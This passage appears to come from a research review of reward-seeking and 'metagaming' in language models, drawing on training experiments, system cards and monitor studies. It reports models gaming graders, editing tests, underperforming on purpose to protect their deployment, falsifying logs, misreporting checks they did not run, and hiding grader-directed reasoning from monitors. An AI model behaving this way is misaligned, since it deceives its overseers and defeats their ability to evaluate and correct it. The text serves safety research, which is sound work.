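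*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) raises the concern that a model may accept a planted belief without applying it everywhere it should. Training a model to game its rewards can lead it to misbehave in unrelated situations, perhaps because it learns that it is the kind of system that cheats. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about 56,000 documents that presented such gaming as helpful to developers, who can use it to find and fix flaws. A model that fully believed this would have had no reason to see itself as a cheat, but the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. The belief and the training recipe differed from those in the o3 experiment, so this result doesn't undermine the gaps measured there. But it suggests that a small gap could mean the model hasn't fully absorbed the belief, even if it would follow the grader once it had.

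### An end or a means

The gap is the same whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its aims. The o3 experiment therefore can't distinguish these two cases, just as the switch test can't distinguish the signal policy from the retention policy.

In *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, some of the researchers say they think present models probably seek approval for its own sake, and that there may be a continuous range between such models and ones that seek it for an ulterior motive. They say their results fit either kind, so their opinion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the gaps.

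They also suggest how to separate the two. The experiment changed the model's beliefs about what the grader wants, and a new one could instead change its beliefs about what the grader can do. One copy of a model could learn that graders decide which models stay in use, and another that a grader's score has no later consequences. Both copies should try equally hard to please the grader if the model wants approval for its own sake, but the second should try less hard if the model wants approval as a means to something later.

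This is the equivalent of telling the corridor agent that the run is its last whatever the result, but it is harder to do with a language model. The experimenters would have to guess the model's long-term goals to choose a consequence that affects them. They would also have to make the model believe the right thing. When they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a test of ability would lead developers to remove its knowledge, the model sometimes concluded that its knowledge had already been removed. It then did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer clever enough to do well.

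The gap is also consistent with a model that follows the grader because it takes the grader to be a good judge of code, much as an agent in de Font-Reaulx's account treats reward as evidence. Some of the documents may encourage this by presenting the grader's preferences as a sign of expertise, and one links comprehensions to a 96% pass rate on checks of code quality. This explanation is plausible for matters of style, but the promise task makes it less likely to be the full explanation, because a grader's approval is poor evidence that lying to a supervisor is good conduct.

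### Turner's criteria for a reward optimiser

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that optimises reward, and has published conditions that would prove the prediction wrong. A published result would have to show a system trained by reinforcement learning that

- chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in more than 70% of cases and across varied tasks;
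- does so because of standard training, and not because someone told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and doesn't merely find unintended ways to complete tasks.

The table compares these conditions with the experiments that come closest to meeting them.

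| Evidence | Prefers reward to the task | Results from standard training | Influences the signal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late o3 checkpoint | Not tested in the right form | Probably | No |
| Redwood Research's models | Not shown across varied tasks | Largely | Arguably, by editing tests |
| 2024 tampering study | No, 0.14% of trials | Doubtful, since the tasks taught cheating in stages | Yes |

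The 87% for the late o3 checkpoint is above Turner's threshold, but it measures how often the model gives up honesty for reward, not how often it gives up the task. Breaking the promise both finishes the program and pleases the grader. The style tests don't make the model choose between the task and reward either, because the program works with either kind of quotation mark. Højmark and colleagues report one example that does involve this choice. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. One example isn't enough to establish how often the model does this on one task or across varied tasks.

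The o3 results come closer to meeting the second condition. The checkpoints came from a real training run, and the gap grew as the run went on. The documents described what the grader prefers but included no instruction to act on those preferences.

The third condition depends on where we draw the line between gaming and tampering. A test file is part of the process that produces the reward, so a model that edits it is tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Turner might answer that a model can edit a test just to make its program pass, with no further interest in the signal. Redwood Research's models show some interest in the grader outside such tasks, but nobody has shown that in most situations they would give up a task to get reward.

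None of these experiments meets all three conditions, so they do not refute Turner's prediction. But the third condition is stricter than the definition of a reward optimiser that Turner uses elsewhere, which requires only that a system reliably choose reward over completing the task. A system could meet that definition by always producing whatever the grader scores highly, without ever interfering with the reward signal. The o3 experiment gives some reason to expect such systems, which would not strictly contradict Turner's prediction.

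Turner also predicts that if a reward optimiser did appear, its behaviour might only reflect the stereotype of reward-seeking AI in its training text. To count against this prediction, a result would have to meet the first three conditions and also rule out that explanation, for example by appearing in a model trained on no text about AI. The o3 experiment can't rule it out, because all its checkpoints began with the same training text.

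Researchers could test the idea by changing what a model reads before reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used a similar design to study gaming, with one set of documents about a Claude that never games its rewards and another about a Claude that often does. The documents discuss gaming without demonstrating it, and the researchers measure gaming straight after this reading and again after further training. If two models read different sets and then went through the same reinforcement learning, the difference between their grader gaps would show how much the stereotype contributes.

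## What models say and do during training and use

The o3 experiment measured how models behaved after researchers gave them false beliefs about a grader. Models also write about graders without being given such beliefs. Developers find these remarks in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and publish some of them in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models.

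### Reasoning about unseen graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study such remarks in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In tabletop games, players "metagame" when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a language model, metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about hidden tests that nobody has mentioned, whether or not those tests exist.

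In one example, the model is told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It considers using code anyway to make sure its answer is right, but obeys after reasoning that someone could see the code. An observer who saw only the behaviour would record that the model had followed its instructions.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked this reasoning during part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They gave the model alignment tests, which check for misbehaviour such as lying. The share of answers containing a remark that the task seemed to be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model's training included no alignment tasks. On ability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general became more common on both kinds of test.

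In one test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it to. This suggests that training changed what the model tended to reason about more than what it could infer.

The numbers depend on what counts as part of the task. The online essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects that any capable model will consider where its input came from, and that the model can't know which of its thoughts the test's designer would regard as outside the scenario. One of the two researchers agreed in the comments that the concept is loosely defined. The objection matters less for the trend, since the researchers applied the same definition throughout the run.

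Other models reason in similar ways. Apollo Research cites early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output to suit. It also cites an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained access to correct answers it had no permission to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model was therefore not simply maximising its score on the task.

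Sometimes the behaviour is clear even without the model's reasoning. The testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. According to Apollo Research, METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

### Awareness that models don't put into words

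A model can also represent a grader internally without writing about it. Apollo Research reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 studies coding tasks in more detail. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder to translate the model's internal activity at 50 random points in each transcript into short descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), introduced this tool. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

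Awareness of a grader is "nominal" if the model merely registers that the grader exists, and "exploitative" if the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Most of this awareness was nominal, and the exploitative kind appeared almost entirely in tasks whose graders Anthropic considered easier to exploit. For those tasks, the firm Digital Applied (2026) reports unstated awareness in about 24% of training episodes and the exploitative kind in 6%. Both kinds became more common during training. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

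To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers weakened the corresponding pattern of internal activity while the model worked. This made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, point out its good conduct, or say it was following the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. These habits are superficial, and the researchers saw little effect on how the model solved the problems. But the result is good evidence that a model can act on unstated beliefs about a grader.

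The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so the researchers compared its results with a simpler measure of internal activity, which broadly agreed. They also studied a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that agreement among the earlier card's evaluators may reflect shared assumptions, because most of them came from the same family of models. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 has a similar weakness, because a Claude model did the judging.

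### After training

Safety training doesn't reliably stop models from reasoning about graders. The table shows how often o3 metagamed in three of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, late in its capabilities training and in the version OpenAI released.

| What the test checks for | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
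| Doing badly on purpose when a high score has bad consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log test, misbehaviour fell along with metagaming, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own reasons or was still reasoning about oversight without writing it down.

These tests put the model under unusual pressure, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The two figures aren't comparable because the samples came from different models and used different units. Both figures count only metagaming that appeared in what the models wrote. Similarly, Anthropic's internal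 measurements for Mythos 5 showed much less awareness of graders in the company's own everyday use than in training.

Even among tests, how often a model reasons about grading or oversight can depend heavily on the details. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes a test with about 100 variants. Only one variant, which asked for a realistic phishing email, led the model to reason extensively about grading or oversight.

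Models sometimes reason about a grader outside training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case from internal use in which the model ran a command to open a website despite clear instructions not to. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader might see this, although nobody was training it. If the descriptions are right, habits of thought from training can continue when there is no reward to earn.

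### Four readings of one sentence

Turner gives four readings of a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X": the model may be using loose wording, imitating its training text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or pursuing reward as an end. The published transcripts contain some support for each reading.

When a model writes "reward" in its reasoning, it might mean little more than "doing well", because models use words oddly there. The late o3 checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. It also wrote "Redwood", apparently after the research organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and applied the name to almost anything connected with deception, testing or alignment. Because of this odd wording, searches for obvious terms can miss reasoning about graders. As training went on, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"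 for oversight outside the task, and the researchers noticed this only after a lot of reading.

Models could have learned to talk about reward by imitating their training text, but imitation alone doesn't explain why such talk became more common during reinforcement learning. A model that began by imitating a reward-seeker might also come to act like one, so a phrase that came from the training text could still affect behaviour.

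The test of deliberate failure offers some support for the view that models seek reward as a means to something else. In this test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will prevent its deployment. The released o3 underperformed on purpose in 10.8% of samples, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it did so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities. A model that wanted a high score for its own sake would have no reason to underperform unless it believed that the real grader was rewarding low scores. It could believe this because, when metagaming, it may be guessing at a grader behind the one in the story.

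In one test, the model has to give a safety board a copy of answers it gave privately. It works out which answers would maximise its final reward and writes, "we only care about grade for this conversation". This is the clearest statement of valuing reward as an end, since taken literally it rules out valuing reward as a means to some later goal. But it could be loose wording or imitation, and a model may be wrong about its own motives. Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the reasons for the model's misbehaviour can't be read directly from its chain of thought.

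### When the reasoning and the action differ

In the same test, o3 reasoned more about oversight and what the grader might reward as training went on. Its rate of misbehaviour fluctuated but ended close to where it started. If the reasoning controlled the behaviour, some of it must have led the model to misbehave and some to comply, so that the effects cancelled out.

Models also act to please graders without saying so. In tests that Apollo Research designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without the reasoning. The share is higher if the model sometimes reasoned about the grader and then did something else.

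Claude Opus 5's training transcripts contain simpler mismatches between its reasoning and its answers. When asked how likely some code was to compile, the model settled on 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explanation. On a visual puzzle, it guessed the answer in its reasoning because the puzzle looked familiar, then told the user it had checked how the diagonals met. In an expense audit, it planned in its reasoning to point out that two charges overlapped, but left this out of the final report. A description of its internal activity at that point included the thought that the grader probably wouldn't care.

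*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from a flexible pursuit of reward. Its example is Claude Opus's habit of making its work look more successful than it is. The model readily accepts that a particular user dislikes this, but it is almost impossible to get it to stop. This is what one would expect of a reflex, since a model trying to please the user, or a judge standing in for the user, should change its behaviour.

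In the comments, one of the metagaming researchers cited the o3 experiment as evidence that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants. The essay's author already accepted this and replied that the behaviour depends on the context. The experiment and the everyday example are compatible, since the same model could pursue reward in tasks that resemble its training and act on reflex elsewhere.

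### Which transcripts reach the reader

The transcripts in system cards are mostly chosen because they are striking. Apollo Research labels its examples as cherry-picked. Anthropic's review of Opus 5 covered summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes, so a behaviour that occurred once in 10,000 episodes would supply about 150 examples. The problems it found included attempts to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of doing the requested task, but the review gives no rate for them. It found no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

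Critics can also be selective about their examples. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* focuses on a confusing transcript in which o3 gives a wrong answer about whether its developers are overseeing it. The researcher objected that readers would mistake the most confusing case for a typical one.

Some transcripts are evidence against reward-seeking. Anthropic sampled 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities in versions of Opus 5, looking for deliberate underperformance. An automated grader flagged 18 as possibly concerning or strange. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to score more points but decided against it, because it would be gaming the test or would defeat the purpose of the task. A model that always put its score first would have taken the points. The 16 cases don't show how often the model turns down such points, because Anthropic wasn't looking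 for cases where it took them. The model may also have declined because it expected someone to penalise cheating.

The written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by watching the model. Training a model not to write about graders could make this worse by teaching it to hide its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are instead using the written reasoning to check new detection methods while it is still legible enough to study.
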